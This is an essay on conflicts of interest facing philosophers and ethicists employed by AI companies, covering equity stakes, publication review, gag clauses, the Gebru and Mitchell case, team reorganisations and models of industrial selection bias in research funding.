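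A conflict of interest does not, however, prove an argument wrong. The New Republic describes an experiment in which doctors rated identical research reports as less rigorous when the reports were labelled as industry-funded. Specialists can examine the argument in a company philosopher's published paper on machine consciousness, so the author's salary should make little difference to them. A conflict matters most in private advice about a release, which outside readers cannot examine.

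### What a company philosopher stands to lose

A company philosopher's most obvious secondary interest is salary. One commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, but noted that Carlsmith's job might be on a different scale. Carlsmith intends to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave. Many people find this harder once their mortgage depends on the salary.

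Career prospects can also create a conflict, because only a few companies build frontier models and a philosopher with a reputation for blocking releases might struggle to get another job at one. Friendships with colleagues can do the same. Rodwin counts loyalty to friends as a divided loyalty, and the law often treats the financial interests of close associates as a person's own.

Privileged access is an unusual source of conflict because it is also the main reason to think an insider can give better advice. A philosopher inside a company can study unreleased models and talk to the people who train them, but the company can take this access away. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly to see frontier development directly after years of writing about it from a distance. A philosopher who gave up this access to avoid the conflict would lose much of the justification for the job.

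Shares are the most direct source of conflict, because their value can depend on the decision the philosopher is advising on. Suppose a philosopher earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million in company shares. $2 million have vested, so the philosopher would keep them after leaving, and $1 million have not. The philosopher advises the company to halt the release of a new model, and a halt would lower the share price by 20%. The table shows the philosopher's loss on shares in three situations.

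| What happens | Philosopher keeps all the shares | Philosopher has pledged half to charity |
|---|---|---|
| The company halts the release | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| The company gives up AI and its shares become worthless | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| The company ignores the advice and the philosopher resigns | $1 million | $500,000 |

A philosopher who has pledged nothing loses a year and a half's salary if the company follows the advice. Resigning in protest costs even more. A philosopher who then takes a university post at $100,000 loses $1.3 million in the first year, including the drop in salary. These losses give the philosopher a financial reason to avoid the argument altogether.

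Owning shares also gives the philosopher some reason for caution, because a harmful release can damage the company. Suppose the release could cause a scandal that would cut the share price by 60%, costing the philosopher $1.8 million. Halting it is then the better financial choice only if the probability of a scandal is above one-third. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss from releasing is $180,000, so the philosopher is on average $420,000 better off if the company goes ahead. The people who would be harmed would presumably want the company to stop at a much lower probability than one-third. Owning shares adds even less caution about human extinction, since the philosopher would lose everything anyway.

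One adviser rarely decides whether a company releases a model. If a halt would cost the philosopher $600,000 and their advice raises the chance of one by ten percentage points, the expected cost of giving that advice is $60,000, which a conscientious person might well accept. The subtler danger is that the philosopher examines a worrying test result a little less carefully and so never advises a halt.

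Anthropic raises a version of this problem in job interviews. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. The question may put off people who care only about money, but it is a poor test of how shares will affect someone later, because applicants can guess which answer the company wants and do not yet have any shares to lose.

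### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader he addressed as Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. Adam thought that someone whose job includes evaluating Claude's character and constitution should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or release is unsafe. He was less concerned about the shares Carlsmith already owned in other companies that would benefit from AI, because employees usually have much more influence over the value of their own company.

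Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said it involved more than bias, because even a shareholder who sees the facts clearly might prefer an outcome that is worse for the world. Refusing equity would largely solve this, though an employee might still keep quiet to protect a cash salary. But Carlsmith wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for reasons such as security, freedom to fund his own projects, and perhaps raising children. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up if he later concluded that he should. He also noted that he would have a conflict even before any shares vested, because he would receive them only if he stayed long enough.

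This answer is unusually frank, but it leaves the decision about when to give up the equity to the person whose judgement the equity might distort. Carlsmith's point about pay policy is stronger. If companies withheld shares from safety staff and so paid them much less than other staff, some good researchers would choose to work on making models more powerful instead. A company could avoid this by replacing the shares with cash of equal value. Carlsmith raised that option without endorsing it.

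Another Anthropic employee with equity replied that the shares had very little effect on their decisions. When they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, they did not notice the shares influencing them, and were not sure they had ever thought about the shares at those times. A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is not good evidence. The employee agreed that this was a risk but still felt sure the effect was tiny.

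The reader had the stronger argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of employees who are not influenced by their shares would report no influence, and that 85% of those who are influenced would report the same. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should raise the chance of no influence only from 50% to 53% after hearing the employee report none. The employee's other evidence was somewhat better because it concerned behaviour. They put little effort into reducing their tax bill, which would be odd for someone strongly motivated by the value of the shares.

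The employee had also pledged half of their equity to charity and had found the decision easy. Such a pledge protects well against greed because it reduces what a person stands to lose. It protects much less against wanting the company to do well, because it gives the charities a stake in the company's success, and a donor presumably cares about the charities. According to another comment, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and matches later employees' gifts one for one on up to a quarter. If the philosopher in the example has pledged $1.5 million and qualifies for the larger match, the charities can expect $6 million. A 20% fall in the share price would cost them $1.2 million if the match falls with it, twice what the philosopher would have lost by keeping every share.

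The employee answered that their own pledge hardly mattered, because colleagues with similar priorities planned to give away far more. Even without the pledge, the employee said, they would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This may be correct about the effect of one person's shares, but it also implies that an employee who cares about the causes those colleagues plan to fund has a large conflict of interest even without owning any equity.

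The employee thinks social surroundings distort judgement far more than shares do, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably has at least ten times as much effect on how someone thinks about these questions. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, gives this some support, arguing that the wish for recognition from like-minded colleagues may be a stronger source of conflict than money. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith had a related worry that it might be an echo chamber. He planned to stay in contact with people who hold other views, but would not promise that his own would never move closer to his colleagues', since they might turn out to be right. An employee whose views shift in this way will find it hard to tell whether he has learned from his colleagues or given in to them.

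One commenter accepted that friends and colleagues might be the greater influence, and concluded that people should refuse the equity and also plan for the social pressure. That seems right. The National Academies committee says that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but does not claim that money corrupts people more than other influences do. A philosopher can give up shares much more easily than colleagues, but giving up the shares would not remove every financial pressure. If the philosopher in the example took only cash but had ten friends at the company with $3 million in shares each, a halt would still cost those friends $6 million in total.

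Commenters also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a warning more convincing. One suggested that calls to prioritise safety are more credible from people who would lose money if others listened. Another replied that this could work inside a company, where an employee can tell colleagues that they are all in the same position, but that the public often assumes that talk of extinction is good for business. Jacob Coxon's resignation fits the second view. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from its valuation. This answered the suspicion that his warning was marketing for Anthropic. He still had equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but he had criticised both companies.

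One Anthropic employee tried to deal with the problem by writing down, before joining and as issues arose later, what would lead them to quit. The list included severe or deliberate violations of the company's safety policy, and the employee resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. This is more useful than relying on introspection at the time, at least for events that are easy to recognise. But the list also included coming to believe that Anthropic was bad for the world overall, and the conflict of interest could bias that judgement.

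### Whether an employee owes anyone impartiality

A defender of company philosophers can use Rodwin's legal definition to deny that they have a conflict of interest. On this view, employees owe loyalty to their employer, and equity strengthens that loyalty. The defender can argue that philosophers should be treated like sales managers, who own shares without objection because nobody expects impartial advice from them.

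A philosopher's duty to the employer partly addresses the conflict of interest. A company that hires someone to judge whether its model behaves well needs an honest assessment, just as it needs honest figures from its accountants. A philosopher who understates a model's faults to protect the share price fails the employer as well as the public. This duty to be honest exists even if the philosopher owes nothing to anyone outside the company.

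Some companies also claim a wider purpose. Anthropic describes its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Carlsmith takes this to mean that every employee's job includes, in some sense, making sure their equity does not lead them to increase the danger from AI. But a mission statement is a weak basis for a duty to the public if only the company can enforce it, and a philosopher at a company without such a mission would lack even that basis.

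Pharmacists who work for retail chains have a clearer duty to outsiders. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* examines how they balance being health professionals with being shop employees. A pharmacist has to put a customer's health before the shop's sales, whatever the manager prefers. The parallel is imperfect because philosophers have no comparable licence to lose. It is closer if a company encourages the public to trust a product because philosophers worked on it. People who rely on that assurance have some claim to the philosophers' honest judgement.

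The objection therefore holds for some jobs but not others. A philosopher who openly argues for the company's position on regulation is an advocate, and readers should expect them to be partial. One who tests models for moral competence, or advises on whether to release them, has accepted a role that needs independent judgement.

A philosopher who also has a university post has further obligations. Henry Shevlin is continuing to teach and do research part-time at Cambridge alongside his job at Google DeepMind, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. In his CV, Shevlin (2026) lists a book on the ethics of social AI under contract with Cambridge University Press, a place on the editorial board of a journal about AI and consciousness, and a personal gift of $50,000 from Google in 2022 for work on language models and empathy.

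As a scholar, Shevlin has a duty to research and teach without favouring anyone's products. Google pays his salary and makes chatbots, so a book on the ethics of social AI could affect its business. This is a conflict of interest under both Dennis Thompson's definition and Rodwin's, whether or not the book is fair. None of this is evidence that Shevlin's conclusions are biased. Scholars without a company post also have secondary interests, such as the recognition that criticism of AI can bring, and the Office of Research Integrity, a US government body, says that non-financial conflicts permeate academic research.

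Holding both a university post and a company post can also create conflicts that don't involve money. For example, a philosopher might supervise a dissertation on whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, and have seen an unpublished company study of the same question. The philosopher would owe it to the student to mention the study and to the company to keep it confidential. The National Academies committee would call this a conflict of obligation, because both duties have a serious claim to come first. Rodwin would count it as a conflict of interest arising from divided loyalties. If the philosopher just had too little time for the student, the committee would call that a conflict of commitment.

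Giving up the university post removes these conflicts, but it can make the financial one worse. Ben Levinstein worked at Anthropic while on leave from a tenured post at the University of Illinois. *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (Leiter Reports, March 2026) announced that he would leave the university that autumn to continue at the company. A philosopher on leave can resign from a company on principle and return to a secure job, but one who has given up tenure may not find a comparable job, since permanent posts in philosophy are scarce. Anyone who continues to publish as a scholar after leaving a university still owes readers honest research while depending on the company for a living.

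## What an employed ethicist may study and publish

Pay and friendship distort research by biasing the researcher's judgement, but an employer can also influence the research of a philosopher whose judgement is perfect. The company decides what its staff work on, what information they can see and which papers they can publish, and it can do all this without telling anyone what to conclude.

### How a study can fail without anyone forbidding it

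Suppose a philosopher at a frontier developer suspects that people who ask a chatbot for moral advice gradually get worse at making moral decisions themselves. The philosopher needs a manager's agreement to spend time on the question. The manager has a model to release in six weeks and would rather have help deciding how it should answer users who mention suicide, which is urgent and plainly worthwhile. The study doesn't happen this quarter, although nobody has rejected it.

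If the manager agrees, the philosopher still needs months of real conversations, which the company's privacy lawyers may have good reasons to withhold. The study may also need an older version of the model that no team still maintains. Without these, the philosopher can write a conceptual paper on moral dependence, which will embarrass the company much less than a measurement would.

Suppose the study goes ahead and finds that heavy users do get worse. Company reviewers will read the paper before it goes to a journal. They can legitimately check for things like trade secrets, users' private details and mistakes. But they can also ask for a milder title, another experiment or a section on the product's benefits, and each request may be reasonable on its own. Confidentiality rules stop the philosopher from mentioning the result to academics working on the same problem until the reviewers clear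 the paper, and by then the company may have replaced the model it describes.

The remaining pressure comes from the philosopher's career. If promotions go to people who help get products out, staff learn to propose projects that do so. Managers can also move a team further from work on the models, close it, or dismiss someone. Dismissal is probably the least important of these powers in practice, because a philosopher who wants to keep the job will drop the riskiest proposals long before managers consider it.

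David Leslie, a professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, has objected that the "problem space is delimited" for ethicists inside companies. A company asks them how an assistant should treat a grieving user, but not whether to build the assistant. Iason Gabriel replies that good ethical input needs good information, which people inside a company are more likely to have.

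Both could be right. Gabriel's reply is strong on questions about how a particular system behaves, because an outsider can't study conversation logs or an unreleased model. It is weaker on whether a company should build the system at all, since much of the evidence for that is public. Inside information also benefits the public only if it changes a decision or gets published, and the employer has a lot of influence over both.

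An essay by H. Mustafa Akyol, introduced in *Your Sunday Read* (The Philosopher, 2026), takes Leslie's worry further. Akyol argues that institutional pressure can turn thinkers into "hinkers", who apply established frameworks and no longer question their legitimacy. Akyol sees philosophy's essential contribution as challenging an institution's objectives and keeping open the possibility that everyone is asking the wrong questions. This is a fair warning about audits and compliance work. It fits less well with drafting a constitution, where there was little established framework to apply, or with Joe Carlsmith, who has publicly questioned whether any company should be building superintelligence, though he did so in his own writing and not as a task his employer had set.

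### Gebru, Mitchell and Google's review process

The best-known dispute over publication review involved Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in computational language processing, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The paper covered the models' energy use, the biases they absorb from their training text and their potential for spreading disinformation. Google told Gebru to either withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

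Google and its critics disagree about what happened next. Biopolitical Philosophy gives the critics' version, in which Gebru refused, pushed back and was fired. Google says that Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper and why they objected, and that the company declined them and accepted her resignation. A manager also complained about an email Gebru had sent to colleagues. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient, and that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly.

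Gebru had offered to work out a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, but Google ended her employment immediately. Calling this a "resignation" is therefore generous to Google, though the word has some basis. Nobody disputes that, after a review by people it would not name, Google demanded the withdrawal of a paper critical of a technology it was developing. That matters more to the question of control over research than what her departure is called.

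Mitchell's case is less clear. Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. According to press reports at the time, she had been using an automated script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. These accounts may both be true, in which case Google punished her for a breach of security rules that grew out of a dispute about ethics research. Her dismissal is poor evidence that Google fires people for their findings.

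Mich Ciurria, who wrote the Biopolitical Philosophy post, draws the much broader conclusion that companies fire AI ethicists who draw attention to major risks. Two departures from one team can't support that, and Gabriel has kept his job at Google DeepMind while publishing at length on ways an assistant can fail its users. A company may tolerate a critical argument about assistants in general more easily than a critical paper about the product it is about to sell, but two cases can't establish that either.

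"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it, despite Google's attempt to suppress it. It became one of the most cited works in AI ethics, probably in part because of the dispute. Papers that researchers quietly drop get no such attention, so the famous cases are a biased sample of the effects of company review.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a further review for papers on "sensitive topics". It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as analysing faces or categorising people by race or political affiliation. One senior manager, reviewing a paper on content recommendation, told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges.

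### What review does to the published record

A review process can mislead readers even if it never alters a sentence. Suppose a company's researchers finish twenty studies of its models in a year, and ten of them find a serious fault. Reviewers clear all ten favourable papers but only four of the unfavourable ones, and ask for more work on the other six. Although every author is honest and every published paper is accurate, outsiders read fourteen papers of which four, or 29%, report a serious fault, when the proportion across all twenty studies is 50%.

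A reader who knew that reviewers held back six in ten unfavourable papers could correct for it by dividing the four published ones by 0.4 to get the original ten, but only the company has that figure.

Delay can have a similar effect. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. One of them said the company had blocked a paper on security weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers, and said it routinely publishes them after warning the developer concerned. An embargo aimed at competitors may hardly affect a paper on distributive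 justice, but it can delay a test of a particular model's moral competence for most of the time that the model is in use.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to jobs, and that the economist Tom Cunningham had written in a parting message that his team was drifting from research towards advocacy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for solutions because it was a leading builder of AI. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic research. Kwon's argument is a good reason to work on solutions, but it doesn't explain why a company would have to withhold research describing the problem.

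Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, had left in October 2024 with a more measured complaint. He found it hard to publish on everything he considered important because the company had become so prominent and its staff reviewed its publications from so many angles. He had helped write several versions of the review rules and thought it reasonable for a company to have some, but the constraints had become too much for him. His account deserves more weight than an angrier one because he was criticising a system he had partly designed and mostly defended.

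### Agreements not to criticise

A review process can control only what people publish while they work for the company. Non-disparagement terms, which bar someone from criticising a company even truthfully, can last for life.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems grew more capable. He had been a doctoral student in philosophy before moving into AI, so his case is closer than Gebru's to that of the company philosophers. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although under the company's terms he risked losing equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

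The terms became public in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had never taken anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

The secrecy probably did more damage than the ban. When an employee left OpenAI and said nothing, an outsider might reasonably have assumed that they had little to say. Once people learned that the company had been asking departing employees to promise silence and keep that promise secret, they could no longer assume that about anyone who had left.

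Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024. He said that using these terms routinely conflicted with the company's mission, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose that and to raise safety concerns.

The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2026 over the company's military contracts. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) stresses that she objected to current work, not a speculative apocalypse. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she decided to do so anyway. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), she was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned that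 October over military work, and their departures led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts for the same clause.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of a restrictive clause in employment contracts, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause covers. A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson said that new contracts no longer apply it after the job ends, and that employees can raise concerns about safety and responsibility internally.

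*‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026), an openDemocracy interview with Liguori, calls this a U-turn, but it is only a partial one because the old contracts stand. A promise not to enforce the clause has some value, but a future management could withdraw it, and employees are asking Google to delete the clause instead. One of them, quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), said that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people". Liguori's example should reduce the intimidation somewhat, since she broke the clause openly and Google responded by rewriting its contracts.

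In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 overrides such clauses where they would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which means reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health and safety. This helps an engineer who has found a concealed test result much more than a philosopher who objects that a model defers too readily to its operator or that the company has misunderstood fairness, because a moral argument about lawful conduct is usually not a disclosure of wrongdoing in the legal sense. A lifetime ban on criticism could therefore restrict philosophers more than most of their colleagues.

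Google's appeal to its internal channels also depends on what happens to the concerns that staff raise there. In *why i left google deepmind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner says he sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. He says nobody acted on it before Google signed a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, which senior managers had insisted would not happen. By his account, the managers largely ignored his warnings, and the contract's restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. This is only his side of the story, and he resigned over the result. But it suggests that an employee can speak freely to a company's leaders and still have little effect.

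### The terms Carlsmith negotiated

Some employees can negotiate their publishing terms in advance. Carlsmith says he spent a decent amount of time settling his before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there, such as work on Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI.

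These terms are generous by the standards of the industry. A duty to give notice is much weaker than a duty to get permission, though a writer who knows that the communications staff are expecting an essay may still tone it down. Carlsmith showed Anthropic the post announcing his move before he published it, and the published version included his warning about human extinction.

However, this division lets Anthropic veto what Carlsmith writes on the subject he knows best, while he is free to publish on subjects where his knowledge is closest to an outsider's. If working on the constitution led him to think it had a serious flaw, he would need the company's approval to explain the flaw in public. This limits how far Gabriel's point about information justifies the arrangement.

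Carlsmith also expects difficulties that no contract could remove: informal social pressure, access to confidential information, lack of time and extra public scrutiny of anyone at an AI company. He says that if he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. When he negotiated, he had more to bargain with than a new graduate would, because he was well known as a writer and could presumably have declined the job without much hardship.

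### Closing and moving teams

A company that wants less of some kind of research can also reorganise the people who do it. OpenAI has done this repeatedly. In 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. In October 2024, when Brundage left, it closed another team, which worked on readiness for very capable AI. In February 2026 it broke up its small mission alignment team, reassigned the members and called the change routine.

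Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a change weakens the work. Ethics staff who move into a product team may have more influence on the product than they had in a department of their own, but they may also have less time for research and a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. It would help to know whether the same people still have the same access to models and computing power and the same permission to publish, but companies seldom disclose this when they announce a reorganisation.

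Google's latest change raises the same problem, although the company didn't close a team. In August 2026 it moved its AI responsibility team, about ninety people, out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access and independence and be less able to detect threats. The fear about access seems well founded, because people who share a department with the model builders hear about problems earlier than people who have to ask. The team could become more or less independent, because it will no longer answer to the people whose models it assesses but will answer to a department whose job includes defending Google to regulators.

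### What ethics staff tell interviewers

The cases so far come mostly from people who left, often angrily. A few academic studies have interviewed ethics staff more systematically, but they describe the industry before AI companies hired most of their philosophers.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", people whom technology companies had made responsible for ethics across the whole organisation. They found that these staff had to work within beliefs that Silicon Valley already held: that talented engineers could resolve ethical problems by themselves, that any problem has a technical solution, and that a company can only do what the market will reward. An ethics owner who challenged these beliefs risked being ignored, while one who accepted them could work only on questions that fitted them. This is close to Leslie's delimited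 problem space, although nobody set the limits on purpose.

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said their companies acted on ethical problems mainly in response to outside pressure, and that nobody was clearly accountable for the result. If that is typical, a company's ethicists may owe some of their influence inside it to outside critics.

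Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. They also struggled to show progress, because managers rewarded measurable goals and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. As a result, individuals took on personal risk whenever they raised a concern, and people from marginalised groups felt this risk most. A company could create all of these obstacles while sincerely wanting its ethicists to succeed.

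Interviews can reveal how such obstacles work, including ones an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, but they are a poor guide to how common the obstacles are. If 15 people in a random sample of 25 said that a reorganisation had disrupted their work, the true share in the industry could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, and these samples were not random. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, while those bound by the strictest agreements may not talk at all. Interviewers also rarely hear the manager's side, so they can't tell whether a company turned down a study because it was threatening or because it was badly designed.

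Interviews cannot show what would have happened to a product if the ethicist had been free to study it. But an interviewer can ask people which projects they gave up before proposing them, which a company's publication list does not show.

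## How industry money can tilt a field without corrupting anyone

A company's review rules and confidentiality clauses restrict only the people who work for it, but it can influence a whole field by choosing whom to hire and fund. If it picks people whose honest views already suit it and gives them more time, better access or a larger audience, their work becomes more visible than their colleagues'. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind.

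Many company philosophers held their views before any company paid them. Joe Carlsmith, for example, had written about the risks of AI for years before he joined Anthropic. This is good evidence against the suspicion that a salary bought his opinions, but it does not address industrial selection, in which a company chooses among people who already have opinions.

### The heart drugs

The standard case comes from cardiology. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so some researchers in the late 1970s thought that suppressing it with drugs would prevent the attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this idea became accepted. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed it, warned that the drugs could make the condition worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients died, which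 took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged a drug by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and chaired an industry conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. The cheaper measure gradually became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. They had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

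Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after the companies began paying him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Corruption explains neither fact well. The companies had found researchers who sincerely preferred a convenient method and had helped them do more work than anyone else.

### Holman and Bruner's model

A historical case can't rule out that money influenced the researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which money could not influence the simulated researchers.

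Twenty simulated researchers choose between two options. Option A (no drug) succeeds 50% of the time, and option B (the drug) succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

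The researchers use different methods, so each has their own success rate for each option, which the simulation draws at random around the true rate. Someone who checks heartbeats instead of deaths might record the drug as succeeding 52% of the time. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that person's share of all trials, so a researcher who runs 100 of the group's 1,500 trials has a one-in-fifteen chance of being copied.

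Industry then funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's benefit by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The funding lets each of them run 20 or 100 extra trials a round. It doesn't change anyone's method or reasoning, but fewer researchers end up choosing the better option, and the number falls further as funding rises. If all the researchers use the same method, industry can't select among them and the effect disappears.

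Public money can worsen the effect of industry funding. When Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave grants to people who were productive because industry had already funded them. The research community did much better when the public funder ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no company could know in advance how favourable each researcher's results would be. In their simulation of 100 scientists, the industry funder started without this knowledge and learned from the results it paid for. It still moved the scientists away from the truth, and did so more easily when their methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. The two models show that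 industrial selection doesn't require dishonest researchers or an all-knowing company, but they can't show how common it is.

### A field that shifts while its members do not

The researchers in these models change their beliefs as evidence comes in. But a literature can shift even if no researcher changes their beliefs, as a simpler example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 100 philosophers write about whether companies should sell AI companions to lonely people. Thirty are in favour and seventy against, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds twenty of the thirty supporters, who can now teach less and publish three papers a year. Supporters now publish 70 papers a year, the same number as opponents. Someone who reads the journals will think the profession is evenly divided, although a survey would still find 70% of it opposed.

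Now suppose that ten philosophers retire each year, at first three supporters and seven opponents, and that their replacements adopt each view in proportion to the papers published for it. Five of the first ten replacements will be supporters. If retirements stay proportional to each side's numbers and the company always funds twenty supporters, the field changes as follows.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Supportive papers a year | Opposing papers a year | Supportive share of papers |
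|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| First year of funding | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| After ten years | 48 | 52 | 88 | 52 | 63% |

Supporters become the majority in the twelfth year, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the company had funded twenty philosophers regardless of their views, about six would have been supporters and fourteen opponents, and the supportive share of papers would have stayed at 30%. The money tilts the field only because the company chooses whom to fund based on their views.

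Hiring can have the same effect, because philosophers who think it wrong to work for a frontier developer don't apply. Even if a company hired at random from its applicants, nearly everyone it hired would think working there was acceptable, whatever the rest of the profession believed. Views that suit a company can still be critical of it. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might help cause human extinction, but he also thinks a person with this fear can reasonably work there. His presence makes that second opinion more visible than the opinion of someone who stayed away.

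### The tobacco strategy

Industrial selection is one of several ways companies have influenced research without faking any. The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender call these techniques the "tobacco strategy" in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, a 2026 post promoting an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose industry ties. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway coined the term in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

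In December 1953, as newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of the big American tobacco companies agreed to counter the findings with research of their own. They set up a committee under a prominent geneticist, which paid for studies that might cast doubt on the link with cancer and publicised independent studies that did. By 1986 its successor was boasting of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) points out that most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking.

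A company can mislead people just by choosing which honest studies to publicise, because some honest studies reach the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, and each study tests the new treatment on ten patients. In about 26% of the studies, the new treatment will work for four patients or fewer, making it look worse than the old one. With 1,000 patients in each study, it will look worse in fewer than one study in a thousand. A company that wants to discredit the treatment will therefore have many honest results to publicise if studies are small, but almost none if they are large.

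*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulated how a propagandist could mislead policy makers without corrupting any scientists. The propagandist saw all the scientists' results and passed only the misleading ones to policy makers. In many runs, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did worse when policy makers listened to more of the scientists, when the treatments being compared differed greatly, and when each study was large.

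Companies can also pay for accurate research that distracts people from their products. Coca-Cola funded research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that social media companies have done something similar by supporting research on why users share false stories rather than on how platforms spread them.

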